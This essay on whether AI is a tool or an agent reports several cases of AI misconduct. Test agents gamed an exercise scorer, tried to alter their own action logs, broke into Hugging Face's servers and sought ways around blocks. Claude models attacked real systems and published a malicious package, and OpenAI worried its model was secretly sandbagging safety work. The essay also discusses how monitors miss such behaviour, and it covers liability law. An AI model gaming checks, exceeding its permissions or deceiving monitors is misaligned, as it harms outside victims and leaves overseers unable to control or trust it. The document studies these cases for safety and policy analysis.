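| **Waymo self-driving car** | 4 | 4 | 4 | 2 |

A nuclear bomb has enormous physical effects, but Kasirzadeh and Gabriel would not call it an agent, because it pursues no goal. An AI system's efficacy score also depends on where it acts. An agent with complete control over a simulation scores 3, and one with the same control over physical surroundings scores 5. An agent that gets out of a simulation therefore becomes more dangerous even if its capabilities stay the same.

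### A term for harm that nobody chose

The earlier formula for expected harm counted only losses that begin with a holder's misuse. Autonomy calls for another term:

expected harm = holders × (chance of misuse + chance of unchosen harm) × loss

Both chances are per holder and per year. Unchosen harm comes from an act that neither the holder nor any other person decided on.

Suppose ten million people each use an AI agent, 1 in 10,000 of them misuses it in a given year, and each incident costs $10,000. Each agent also does 1,000 tasks a year without supervision, and one task in a million goes badly wrong. The chance of unchosen harm is then about 1,000 × 1/1,000,000 = 1/1,000, and the expected harm is:

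10,000,000 × (1/10,000 + 1/1,000) × $10,000 = $110 million

Misuse accounts for $10 million of this, and harm that nobody chose accounts for $100 million. A licensing law that halved misuse would prevent $5 million of harm. If users checked the agents' steps and caught 90% of the harmful ones in time, they would prevent $90 million. If they grew tired of checking and caught only 20%, they would prevent $20 million.

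People who reason from a tool either set the new term to zero or count only malfunctions in it, such as a rifle that fires when dropped. A manufacturer can measure that risk by dropping 10,000 rifles, and can then fix the faulty part. The risk from an agent is harder to measure. An agent can cause harm without malfunctioning, with every step working as it planned, and it may behave differently when its surroundings look like a test. Millions of agents can also run on the same model and all make the same mistake in the same week, which an average would not show.

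### The Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) is the fullest outside account. Most of the agents ran on an internal research model, and about 5% ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which is publicly available.

OpenAI had given the agents exercises from ExploitGym, a test of hacking skill. Each agent had to break into a practice program through one specified weakness and bring back a secret piece of text, called a flag. ExploitGym's developers estimated that 30–40% of the exercises were unintentionally impossible, because the specified weakness did not let anyone in.

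OpenAI meant to keep the agents apart, but they all installed software from the same internal store. On 8 July, an agent working on an impossible exercise discovered that it could leave messages there, and asked for ideas. Others found the messages and replied. About 1,200 agents eventually used this message board, posting more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week.

Within hours they had worked out how to calculate the flags without breaking into anything. But they had read a paper about ExploitGym and believed an automatic scorer would also check the record of their actions and fail them for cheating. OpenAI ran no such check, so they could have handed in the calculated flags and passed.

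Hundreds of agents spent days looking for ways to fool a check that did not exist. Some tried to alter the records of their own actions. Others deliberately risked failing their own exercise to gather information for the rest. One agent with a large allotment of computing time took over much of the coordination. While active, it issued about a tenth of all the assignments on the board.

The attack on Hugging Face grew out of this search. An agent found working login credentials for the platform exposed on the internet, and on 11 July agents began breaking in, mostly hoping to learn how the scorer worked. About 700 took part, including more than 90% of the 533 that had already been on the board for several hours. They ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

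The agents often wrote in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task. One refused to take part. Another vetoed a plan to email a dataset's owner because it judged that this would manipulate a person. METR found that three to six agents considered alerting a human, but none did. Many agents stopped running at the same moment on 12 July, and METR could not establish why. Hugging Face locked out the rest the next day.

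METR's account gives good support for the size of the message board and for the attack having happened, but it is less certain about the agents' motives. Its three investigators had six days at OpenAI and more than a thousand transcripts, most of them extremely long, so they had to rely on GPT-5.6 Sol to read them. Some of the attackers ran on the same model, and the investigators could not rule out that it had misled them.

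### The break-in through each analogy

Anyone who thinks of AI as a pencil expects a badly set task to produce a bad answer. The analogy draws attention to the people who set impossible exercises without realizing it, but it gives no reason to expect that an impossible exercise at one company would lead to a break-in at another.

The gun analogy explains more. OpenAI had switched off the filters that normally stop its public model from helping with hacking, which was like handling a gun with the safety off, and the victim was a bystander. But nobody aimed at Hugging Face. A gun that goes off by accident also fires once, in whatever direction it is pointing, while this attack lasted for days and got around obstacles. Licensing would not have prevented it either, because OpenAI would pass almost any test of fitness to hold such a system.

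A blackout is a better comparison for how the attack spread. In August 2003, power lines in Ohio sagged into trees, other lines overloaded, and about 50 million people lost power, though nobody chose it. Similarly, no person or agent planned the break-in at the start, and it spread through a system the agents shared. The comparison fails because the agents looked for ways around a defense, which electric current doesn't do. When Hugging Face rejected requests from OpenAI's servers, agents began working on how to send them from somewhere else.

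The nuclear bomb analogy draws attention to containment, and to tests that go further than their planners expected, as Castle Bravo did. But it exaggerates the loss, which was closer to that of a serious burglary. It also suggests restricting the technology to a few experts, which is the wrong remedy because OpenAI would still have had it. Winner thought the bomb requires a strict chain of command. The agents had something like one, but they had created it themselves, with assignments, vetoes and orders to hold.

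All four analogies leave out the goal that connected the exercise to the attack. An automated analysis of 100 agents that joined at the busiest time found that 97 mentioned gaining access to the scorer or learning about it. In the earlier discussion of Harari, a cook who is told to make dinner takes the ingredients from a neighbour's kitchen. The cook is a closer comparison than any of the four tools, because OpenAI set the task but the agents chose the target.

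### Anthropic's four incidents

The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR has documented dozens more incidents like the break-in across all the major AI companies.

In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its Claude models broke into real systems during hacking exercises built by an outside partner. Each model was told that it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration in the exercises had left it connected.

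In the most serious incident, Claude Mythos 5 set out to publish a malicious package in the public library from which most users of the programming language Python install software. It needed an email address to register, so it looked for cryptocurrency to pay for a phone number, failed, and then found a free email service that the library had not blocked. Fifteen systems installed the package, and the model used a password leaked by one of them to enter a security company's database. In another incident, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company because the company had the same name as the fictional target. The model recognised that the company was real but assumed the company was part of the exercise.

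Anthropic had said in July that these were closer to operational failures, because the models kept writing that they were in a simulation. It later tested that explanation by rerunning Mythos 5 from points partway through the incident with altered evidence. This resembles the causal test of agency, in which one changes the facts to see whether the behaviour changes. Clearer signs that the systems were real made the model more likely to mention possible harm but barely changed what it did, and it stopped only when the evidence was unmistakable. By contrast, Opus 4.7 attacked much less often when Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorised the attack.

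Anthropic now describes the behaviour as misaligned because the models interpreted the evidence in whatever way let them continue, and kept pursuing the task when this could do harm. It found no coordination between models, no attempt to hide anything and no goal beyond the exercise. This makes the incidents less alarming than the one at Hugging Face. But because each model was working alone, they are also hard to dismiss as a fluke caused by 1,200 agents encouraging one another.

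### Work that a model may quietly do badly

A model could also cause unchosen harm by deliberately working worse than it can, which researchers call sandbagging. Transformer reported that when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, the company wrote that it would probably be unable to catch the model sandbagging in secret. Marcus Williams, who works on monitoring at OpenAI, was very worried that Astra was already doing this on safety-related tasks it didn't like.

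A blunt saw cuts badly whatever the carpenter plans to build. If Williams is right, Astra differs from a saw because it works worse when it dislikes the task. A person who objects to an assignment can also refuse it or do it badly without saying so, and employers usually find a refusal easier to deal with.

A model that secretly underperforms on purpose could also spoil OpenAI's own safety tests. The company's researchers warned that a misaligned model might mislead them about how well they can monitor it.

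### The reply that this was poor engineering

Defenders of the tool view can blame poor engineering, since people set the goals, permissions and test conditions in all these cases. McKerchar makes a version of this argument in *When AI doesn’t know the target is real*, written for the security company Sophos. He describes the break-in at Hugging Face as more a story about containment than about an attacker, and argues that the outcome still depends on the basic security practices of the past three decades.

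The facts strongly support this reply. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* describes how an OpenAI team noticed in late May that models in testing were reaching the open internet. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised a second alert, and the staff on duty decided that the test didn't need to stop. According to METR, the agents' activity then caused an outage on 4 July, and OpenAI investigated, wiped the shared store and allowed testing to restart three days later. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) notes that OpenAI did not know its agents were carrying out the attack when it happened. The company was thus less involved than the user at level 5 of Feng and colleagues' scale, who at least observes. Anthropic thinks none of its own incidents would have happened if the exercises had been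 cut off from the internet as intended.

Better engineering would probably have prevented the harm, but that does not show that a human chose the acts. An ordinary fixed script that tried one weakness and failed would have printed an error message and stopped, however badly OpenAI had isolated it.

Different models also behave differently under the same conditions. When Anthropic recreated the Mythos 5 incident in a simulation, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, while the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so about 30% of the time. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a similar test that gave models a difficult or impossible task. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, went beyond the authorised target 48% of the time, while Astra never did.

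Training is engineering too, and The Next Web reports that OpenAI's training had sometimes rewarded agents for exploiting their surroundings. But when engineers have to shape what a system will do when nobody is instructing it, the comparison to a pencil or a gun no longer fits. According to CyberScoop, OpenAI concluded that the break-in was as much a failure of alignment as of security.

### Whether capable systems can stay under control

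In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish what a system can do from its power to change the world, and argue that people decide how much power to give it. A company can control a system without approving every step or simply hoping that it behaves well. It can give the system only the permissions it needs, monitor it, audit its work and install the equivalent of circuit breakers, as engineers do in other fields. Narayanan and Kapoor also think companies have good reasons to do this, because a system that nobody can control is of little use to a business. They expect that a system will have to prove reliable on less important decisions before anyone trusts it with important ones.

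Some of the evidence from 2026 supports the tool analogies. Hugging Face ended the attack by cutting off access, so the agents could still be stopped. Anthropic found that its new monitors, which block dangerous actions as they happen, reliably catch behaviour like that in its incidents. The filters on another of its models, Claude Fable 5, would have blocked the three incidents Anthropic studied in depth.

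The idea that a system will prove itself on unimportant work first holds up less well. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were taking a test, so the testing itself was dangerous. Limited permissions also gave less protection than one would expect. OpenAI had let its agents install software, which sounds harmless, but they used this to communicate and then to reach the internet. Despite the commercial incentive to keep control, the staff on duty did not stop the test in June.

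Monitoring is weaker when it relies on the model's own explanations. Anthropic tested a monitor that reads a model's written reasoning afterward. It would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the model's references to a simulation led the monitor to classify the incident as causing no real harm.

Secret sandbagging would be an even harder case for Narayanan and Kapoor. A break-in leaves traces on somebody else's servers and gives the victim reason to complain, but when a model hands in poor research, there may be no sign that it could have done better. A company could give the model equally hard tasks with different stated purposes and compare the results, though this takes far more effort than reading one result. Narayanan and Kapoor could fairly say that such a comparison is a kind of audit, which they already recommend. The cases are consistent with their claim that people can keep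 capable systems under control, but offer much less reassurance that companies will do so in time.

### Proposals for AI that remains a tool

Some people would rather avoid the problem by building AI that never acts. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, suggested this in 2012 in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute*, a critique of an organisation that worried about the dangers of advanced AI. His model was Google Maps, which works out the best route and displays it, but leaves the driving to the user. He described the difference in terms of what follows the calculation:

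1. Both kinds of AI calculate which action would best achieve some aim.
2. An agent carries out the action. A tool reports it to the user, with its likely results and the alternatives.

Karnofsky thought that even a very advanced AI could work like the map, and that the Singularity Institute had neglected this possibility.

The essayist Gwern Branwen argued in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016) that AI agents would outcompete tool AIs, which leave decisions to people, for two reasons. People are slow, so a company that waits for someone to approve each step will lose to one that doesn't. Agents also learn better, because they can choose which data to collect, which experiments to run and which calculations deserve more time.

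The second proof of Fermat's Last Theorem supports the argument about speed. The agents divided its hardest part into 2,418 tasks. If a person had spent five minutes approving each one, the approvals alone would have taken about 200 hours, seven times as long as the whole run. But speed matters less when a mistake could do serious harm. A hospital that gets a diagnosis in a second can still have a doctor spend ten minutes checking it.

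*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and colleagues, revived the idea of AI that doesn't act. It proposed a "Scientist AI" with two parts, one that would form theories to explain the available data and another that would use those theories to answer questions. Both would express how uncertain they were, and neither would have goals of its own in the world.

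One proposed use of Scientist AI is to guard other AI. Whenever an agent proposed an action, Scientist AI would estimate the probability that it would cause serious harm, and the action would go ahead only if the estimate was below a limit people had set. This partly answers Gwern, since Scientist AI wouldn't have to outcompete agents to be useful.

A finding by Anthropic gives the idea some support. The company showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 the responses the model had received during its incident, one at a time and without the earlier context. The copies were much more likely to recognise that the system was real, so the model could judge the evidence better when it had no exercise to finish. But this finding covers one model in one incident, and nobody knows whether a Scientist AI as capable as the best agents would stay free of goals.

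A tool that only answers questions is also easy to turn into an agent. A short program could query Scientist AI for the step most likely to achieve some aim, carry out that step and repeat the process. Karnofsky's map would also become part of an agent if someone connected it to a self-driving car. A developer can build a system that only answers questions, but keeping it that way requires controlling what other people connect to it.

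Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of AI, argues in *Keep the Future Human* (2025) that the danger comes from combining high autonomy, high generality and high intelligence in one system. A system with only two of the three can be acceptable. A self-driving car has plenty of autonomy but does only one kind of work, and AlphaGo plays Go brilliantly but can't do anything else. Aguirre therefore wants laws that limit the computing power used to train and run AI, and that place the heaviest liability on developers whose systems combine all three.

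Autonomy is the easiest of the three to add later, because it can depend on a setting or a few lines of code. That is a good reason to limit computing power as well, though such limits would face the same problems of detection and trust as the Baruch Plan. A world that kept to Aguirre's rules might also have to give up some results that only highly autonomous systems can produce quickly.

Feng and colleagues suggest a milder measure, in which an outside body would test an agent and certify the highest level of autonomy at which it may operate. The testers would first let the agent attempt its tasks alone, then add approvals, advice and finally direct help until it succeeded often enough. The certificate would lapse if the developer gave the agent new software or moved it to new surroundings. At Hugging Face, however, the agents obtained internet access themselves, so a certificate could have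 lapsed without anyone at OpenAI knowing.

### What today's products show

The products on sale are mostly agents that people can restrict, which partly supports both Karnofsky and Gwern. OpenAI advertises GPT-6 Astra as able to fill in online forms, update customer records and organise a calendar, which goes well beyond displaying a route. But in 2025 Feng and colleagues placed Microsoft's Copilot at level 1 and OpenAI's more independent Operator only at level 2. According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), fully autonomous agents are not yet in operation. That is true if "fully autonomous" means able to do every task without oversight, but the agents in OpenAI's tests had already worked for days without asking anyone's permission.

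Some products also let software approve actions. Anthropic's Claude Code has an "auto mode" in which a filter automatically blocks actions it classifies as dangerous, so the user doesn't have to confirm each one. Anthropic calculates that this filter would have stopped two of its three main incidents. The filter is faster than a person and isn't subject to boredom, but a user who relies on it no longer decides which steps matter.

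Users can give an agent more autonomy without changing any settings. At the software company that He and colleagues studied, AI gained autonomy as people stopped reviewing many code changes, although the company could have had someone check each one.

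## Who is responsible when a person delegates to AI

When an AI agent does harm that nobody chose, people who regard AI as a tool often reply that humans keep agency whatever the AI does. They could mean that humans cause the AI's action, control it, are to blame for it, or must pay for the harm.

Causing damage, controlling the act, deserving blame and owing compensation usually go together. Someone who throws a brick through a shop window causes the damage, controls the throw, deserves the blame and owes the shopkeeper a new window. When someone delegates to an AI agent, some of these can be true of them without the others. Suppose the owner of a block of flats tells an agent to cut the heating bill. One night in January it turns off the heating in an empty flat, a pipe freezes and bursts, and water ruins the flat below.

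| What "humans keep agency" can mean | Who it is in this case |
|---|---|
| **Humans cause the act** | The owner, who switched the agent on |
| **Humans control it** | The caretaker, who could have turned the heating back on but saw a report that all was well |
| **Humans are to blame** | The developer, which knew that the agent ignored frost warnings and sold it anyway |
| **Humans must pay** | The owner's insurance company, which did nothing wrong |

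Every row has a person or a company in it, yet none of them decided to turn off the heating in that flat.

People who argue from the tool analogy often show that someone is responsible in the first sense and then conclude that they are responsible in the third. An opinion piece in Salon turns the slogan "guns don't kill people, people kill people" against AI companies. It points out that people write the code, own the computers and design the tests, and concludes that AI's creators are to blame for any harm. But the makers of a word processor also write the code, and nobody blames them when a customer types a libel. AI companies may well be to blame for some harms, but showing this takes evidence about what they knew and could have prevented.

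### The responsibility gap

In 2004 the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that machines which learn can leave nobody to blame. He called this a responsibility gap. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. People are to blame for what a machine does only if they had enough control over it and could foresee what it would do.
2. A machine that learns can change its own rules while people are using it.
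3. Its makers and users may therefore be unable to control or foresee a particular act.
4. The machine cannot be to blame either.
5. Therefore nobody is to blame for that act.

Robert Sparrow applied the argument to weapons in 2007. He imagined an autonomous aircraft that bombs soldiers who are trying to surrender. Neither its programmers nor the officer who sent it chose the target or could have predicted the choice. Punishing the aircraft would be pointless because it cannot suffer. Sparrow thought a just war requires someone to answer for each death, so he concluded that armies should not use such weapons.

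*Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* (2025), a chapter in a Cambridge handbook, distinguishes a responsibility gap from the more ordinary problem of many hands. In 1987 the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* capsized off the Belgian coast, killing nearly 200 people. A crew member had gone to sleep and left the doors open, someone else had failed to check them, and the designers had not fitted lights in the captain's cabin. Together they deserve a lot of blame, though it is hard to say how much belongs to each. In a true responsibility gap, investigators who knew every fact would still find nobody to blame.

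The break-in at Hugging Face looks more like the ferry case. No person chose the target, but staff at OpenAI set up the tests, left a route to the internet and let the testing continue after a warning.

### Foreseeable kinds of accident

The chapter rejects Matthias and Sparrow's condition that people must have control at the time of a harm to be responsible for it. Its main example is a driver with epilepsy who has a seizure at the wheel and seriously injures a cyclist. The driver had no control over the car when it hit the cyclist, but knew that a seizure was possible and chose to drive anyway. People who knowingly take a risk are responsible for it, and so is an officer who deploys an autonomous weapon or the owner of a self-driving car. They cannot know when or where an accident will happen, but they know, or should have found out, what kinds of accident to expect.

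This answers Sparrow well when the user knows the risk and has a safer alternative. It is less convincing when somebody chooses a self-driving car because it has fewer accidents than human drivers. The car may still hit a cyclist, but the buyer reduced that risk by choosing it. If the manufacturer also tested the car carefully, it is hard to say what anyone did wrong. The chapter accepts that a gap can remain when nobody could have foreseen the consequences.

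Responsibility therefore depends largely on how broadly one describes the kind of accident. If it is enough to foresee that a machine "might do some harm", everybody is responsible for everything, because that is foreseeable for almost any machine. Requiring people to foresee the exact events would excuse nearly anyone, since almost nobody would have predicted that hundreds of AI agents would attack a company to learn how a test was scored. A sensible middle course is to ask whether a foreseeable danger already called for the precaution that would have prevented the harm. Anyone who tests agents on hacking can foresee that one might escape and attack someone outside the test, which is reason enough to isolate the agents properly, whatever motive they turn out to have.

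The chapter also argues that a responsibility gap would matter less than people fear. One purpose of blame is to prevent the same harm from happening again, and a programmer can often do that by repairing the system. Another is to show that the victim mattered, which a funeral also does. Repairs can fix a fault that someone has already found, but a company that never suffers for its mistakes has less reason to look for the next one. A funeral also doesn't support the victim's family financially.

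### Paying without blame

The law can make somebody pay for harm without deciding that they did wrong. To see how, it helps to start with the ordinary rule of negligence, under which people pay only if they were careless. In 1947 the American judge Learned Hand expressed carelessness as an inequality. A person is careless to omit a precaution if:

B < P × L

B is the cost of the precaution, P is the probability of the accident it would prevent, and L is the loss.

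Suppose an AI company could spend $2 million a year on monitoring that would remove a 1% yearly chance of an accident costing outsiders $100 million. The expected loss (P × L) is $1 million a year, which is less than the cost of monitoring, so the company is not careless under a negligence rule if it goes without. If the accident happens, the victims bear the whole loss.

Under strict liability, the company pays the $100 million even though it took reasonable care. It still has no financial reason to buy the monitoring, but it must now cover an average cost of $1 million a year. It may buy insurance, charge customers more or run the agent less. Victims can therefore be compensated even when no one is at fault. But no rule can make a company pay more than it owns, so liability is a weaker deterrent against the largest disasters.

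Employers have long been in a similar position. If a driver carelessly hits a pedestrian while making a delivery, the employer normally has to pay, even if it chose and trained the driver well.

### Moffatt v. Air Canada

One of the first cases about a chatbot's advice involved Jake Moffatt, who looked up flights on Air Canada's website in November 2022 after his grandmother died. The airline's chatbot suggested that he could buy a ticket and apply for the reduced bereavement fare afterwards. He bought one, but employees then told him that Air Canada did not allow this.

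In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), Christopher Rivers of British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal ruled for Moffatt, holding that Air Canada was responsible for everything on its website, including the chatbot. The airline had argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. According to CTV News' *Air Canada chatbot decision a reminder of company liability*, Rivers wrote that the airline was in effect suggesting that the chatbot was "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions", which he called "a remarkable submission".

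Rivers also found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and that customers do not have to check one part of a website against another. According to Mondaq's *It was my chatbot not me*, the airline had to pay $812.02.

Air Canada had to pay for its chatbot's wrong answer to Moffatt, even though nobody at the company chose that answer. The company had put the chatbot in front of customers and could have checked what it told them. The decision, from a small-claims tribunal, does not bind other courts. The case was also easy, since Air Canada would have been just as liable for a mistake on an ordinary web page. The tribunal did not have to decide who is responsible when an AI system does something its owner had no reason to expect.

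### Mobley v. Workday

Derek Mobley's suit against Workday, which sells software for managing staff, is a harder case in American law. Mobley is a Black man over forty who has anxiety and depression. He says he applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's system and got none. He sent one application at 12:55 a.m. and received a rejection less than an hour later. He sued Workday rather than the employers, claiming that its screening tools discriminated by race, age and disability.

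Workday replied that it only supplied software. American discrimination laws cover employers and "any agent" of an employer. An agent in this legal sense is a person or company that acts on someone else's behalf, whether or not AI is involved. In *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* (2024), the federal judge Rita Lin ruled that Workday could count as the employers' agent if Mobley's account was true. Her reasoning had three main steps:

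1. A company that takes over one of an employer's traditional functions, such as hiring, can be liable as the employer's agent.
2. According to Mobley, employers had handed over the work of rejecting some applicants and recommending others.
3. The laws do not distinguish between doing this work with software and doing it with people.

Lin contrasted Workday with the makers of simpler tools. If an employer uses a spreadsheet to sort applicants by date of birth and remove everyone over forty, the spreadsheet's maker is not the employer's agent, because the spreadsheet plays no part in deciding whom to hire. The provider of the email service that carries the rejections is not an agent either. Workday's tools, as Mobley described them, did more than apply the employers' criteria by rote.

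Lin's distinction depends on what work an employer delegated, not on whether the software selected actions in pursuit of a goal, so it differs from the distinction between a pencil and an AI agent. She relied on an earlier case, *Spirt*, in which a firm used mortality tables to calculate pensions, and men received more than women as a result. The tables had no more agency than a pencil, but the firm was liable because the employer had delegated to it the responsibility for benefits. Workday could therefore lose even if it proved that its software was just a tool.

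Lin also described a gap in liability that would exist without this rule. Suppose a vendor secretly designs a tool to reject everyone who attended a historically Black college, and employers use it without knowing. Unless the law can treat the vendor as an agent, nobody is liable for intentional discrimination, because the employers do not intend to discriminate and the vendor is not an employer. The vendor is plainly to blame, so this case differs from the harms Matthias worried about, for which nobody is to blame.

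Lin dismissed Mobley's claims of intentional discrimination but let his claims of "disparate impact" proceed, meaning that a practice disadvantages a protected group, whether or not anyone intended it. So Workday may have to pay even if nobody there wanted to harm older or Black applicants.

The case is still undecided. In May 2025, Lin gave preliminary approval for people with similar age claims to join. Infobae's *Demandan a Workday por presunta discriminación de su software de IA* (2026) reports that more than 15,000 had done so by October 2026. In September the plaintiffs asked to sue on behalf of a class that could include millions of applicants. On 10 November Workday opposed this and asked Lin to break up the group of 15,000. *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* (Mills, 2026) gives the hearing date as 9 March 2027.

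Workday's defence is close to the tool analogy. The Spokesman-Review's *AI weeds out older and minority job applicants, lawsuit against Workday claims* quotes a company statement that its tools "don't make hiring decisions" and that customers keep full control. Workday also argues that each employer sets up the software differently and that nobody has shown the software assessed most of the applications. Evidence can test these factual claims. Workday's description would be fair if recruiters regularly interviewed people whom the software had scored badly, but if they almost never did, the employers' control was only formal.

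### California's suit against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the break-in at Hugging Face and the company's testing in general. He alleges that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI chose to test models it knew were dangerous, in a flawed environment and without proper oversight (L.A. Times, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*, 2026).

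IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) describes the two legal claims. Under the state's Unfair Competition Law, California alleges that OpenAI misled the public about the safety of its testing and let its agents enter other people's systems without permission. The state also calls the testing a public nuisance, an old legal category for conduct that harms a whole community, and argues that the danger of unsafe tests outweighs their social value.

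OpenAI had described the attack as evidence that AI agents can "take dangerous actions that no human directed". That statement and Bonta's claim about who is to blame can both be true, because a person can be to blame for harm they did not direct, as when a zookeeper leaves a cage open and the tiger attacks someone.

Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that Bonta dismisses stories of "rogue AI" as science fiction, yet his complaint describes OpenAI's models as cheating on tasks, hiding their misbehaviour and trying to deceive monitors. Evidence that AI acts on its own can strengthen the case against its developer. According to the complaint, OpenAI told his office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. The more often that happened before the attack, the harder it is for the company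 to say that it could not have expected the attack.

OpenAI says the suit singles it out for a problem every major AI laboratory has identified. This shows the problem is difficult, but it would not be a complete defence in a negligence case. In 1932, Learned Hand's court held the owners of two tugboats liable for losing barges in a storm, because the tugs had no working radios to receive the forecast. Few tugs carried radios at the time, but Hand reasoned that a whole industry can be too slow to adopt a precaution.

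The fines would probably be small. California asks for $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. If the court counted each of the roughly 700 attacking agents as one violation, each defendant would owe $1.75 million (700 × $2,500). A court order changing how OpenAI tests its models could matter much more than the fines. The state also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged misconduct. No court has yet ruled on the claims.

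### Product, representative or person

These cases draw on different bodies of law, and lawmakers are still deciding which should cover AI. The main options are to treat AI as a product, as a means of acting on somebody's behalf, or as a legal person that can be sued.

Product liability makes manufacturers pay for harm from defective goods, often without proof of carelessness. The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive counts software, including AI, as a product, and covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. Courts applying it must consider a product's ability to keep learning after the sale, so a manufacturer cannot defend itself simply by saying that the AI changed later. In the United States, a federal judge in Florida ruled in 2025 that a mother could sue Character.AI over her son's death by claiming that its chatbot app was a defective product. The AI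 LEAD Act, a bill that two senators introduced the same year, would treat AI systems as products nationwide.

*AI is Like…*, Maas's survey of analogies, notes that treating AI as a product misses risks that arise during development. In the attack on Hugging Face, for example, most of the agents ran on a research model that OpenAI had not sold to anyone. The European directive would not have helped for another reason too, since it compensates individual people, not companies.

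Agency law covers people who act through others. The American Law Institute's 2006 summary of this law describes computer programs as instruments of the people who use them, incapable of being agents themselves. Under this "tool by role" view, users still bear the consequences of what a program does. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which nearly every American state has adopted, allows two programs to make a binding contract even if no person knew about it or reviewed the terms. A company whose purchasing software orders too much steel may therefore have to pay for it.

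Acts far from the assigned task are harder to fit into agency law. Employers are often not liable when an employee does something unconnected with the job, such as robbing a bank at lunch. A company might argue the same about an AI agent that attacked a stranger instead of solving its assigned exercise. Since January 2026, a California law, AB 316, has barred people who develop, modify or use AI from arguing in their defence that the AI caused the harm autonomously. They may still argue that nobody could have foreseen the harm. Mills reports that a Connecticut law in force since 1 October bars employers from using AI as a defence to discrimination claims.

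Legal personhood would let a victim sue the AI system itself. It does not require a mind, since companies are legal persons too. In 2017 the European Parliament asked the European Commission to consider a status of "electronic persons" for the most sophisticated robots. The best argument for it is convenience, because if a system depends on a dozen developers, suppliers and users, a victim could claim against one fund without working out each one's share of the liability.

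The drawback is that the people behind the system could use its legal status to avoid liability. Suppose a company registers a risky AI agent as a legal person and gives it $10,000. If the agent does $1 million of damage and the company owes nothing beyond that sum, the victims recover 1% of their loss. Compulsory insurance would give them the same convenience without capping the company's liability. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* adds that punishment makes sense only for something it can affect. Shareholders dislike losing money and directors dislike prison, but nobody has shown that a fine would matter to an AI system.

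In the United States, Idaho in 2022 and Utah in 2024 passed laws that rule out legal personhood for AI, and a bill introduced in Ohio in 2025 would do the same.

| | Product liability | Agency law | Legal personhood |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Who pays** | The manufacturer or seller | Whoever delegated the work, and sometimes the contractor who took it on | The AI system, from its own funds |
| **What the victim must show** | A defect that caused the harm | That the harm came from delegated work | That the AI system broke a legal duty |
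| **Where it works badly** | Harm during testing, before any sale | Acts far from the assigned task | A system with little money |
| **Examples** | EU directive, AI LEAD Act | *Mobley*, Uniform Electronic Transactions Act | Idaho and Utah laws that forbid it |

Product liability and agency law both give AI the role of a tool, because they hold a person or company responsible for it. A court can apply either one even if the AI chooses some of its own actions.

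### How delegation changes what people choose

In all these cases, the law has to assign responsibility for what an AI system did. Delegation can also change what the person asks for. *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis et al., 2025) tested this with a game in which people could profit by lying.

In their first study, 597 participants each saw ten rolls of a die in private. They earned one US cent for every reported 1, two cents for every reported 2, and so on up to six. An honest participant could expect about 10 × 3.5 = 35 cents, while one who always claimed a six would get 60. The researchers assigned people at random to four ways of reporting:

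- **In person.** Participants reported the rolls themselves.
- **By rule.** They told a machine which number to report for each of the six possible rolls.
- **By example.** They chose a set of sample reports for the machine to learn from.
- **By goal.** They set the machine's priority on a scale between accuracy and profit.

People cheated more when they could get a machine to report dishonestly by choosing examples or setting a goal, rather than by telling it exactly what to do. The effect also appeared when delegating was optional.

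People probably cheated less when they wrote rules because they had to spell out the lie, with an instruction such as "when the die shows 1, report 6". With the scale, they only had to move the setting towards profit, and the machine produced the false numbers. The die and the payments were the same in each condition, so the difference came from how people gave their instructions.

The most anyone could expect to gain by lying was 25 cents, and people may behave differently when they could lose a job or hurt someone they know. But Köbis and colleagues point out that earlier research has linked cheating in this game to fare-dodging, misconduct at school and deceptive selling. The experiment is good evidence that vague instructions make cheating easier, but it doesn't show how much they would increase cheating in an office.

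People also use other people in this way. *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* describes an experiment by Hamman, Loewenstein and Weber in which participants chose an agent to decide how much of their money to give away. They tended to choose the agents who would give least, and donations fell. But human agents can refuse, and in later experiments by Köbis and colleagues, they were much less likely than language models to carry out fully dishonest instructions. Telling the models specifically not to cheat at the task reduced their compliance but usually did not eliminate it.

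Delegation does not always make people behave worse. In a collective risk dilemma, each member of a group can pay into a shared fund, and everyone may lose what they kept if the fund misses its target. One paper found that people cooperated more when artificial agents played for them, possibly because people who delegate have to choose a plan in advance and cannot stop paying as soon as someone else does.

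The two results point in opposite directions, but both are evidence against the idea that a tool leaves its user's choices unchanged. "Humans keep agency" is reassuring partly because of that idea, which implies that people will do with AI only what they would have done by hand. Latour similarly claimed that guns change their users, but the evidence for his claim was mostly personal testimony, while the evidence on AI now includes controlled experiments.

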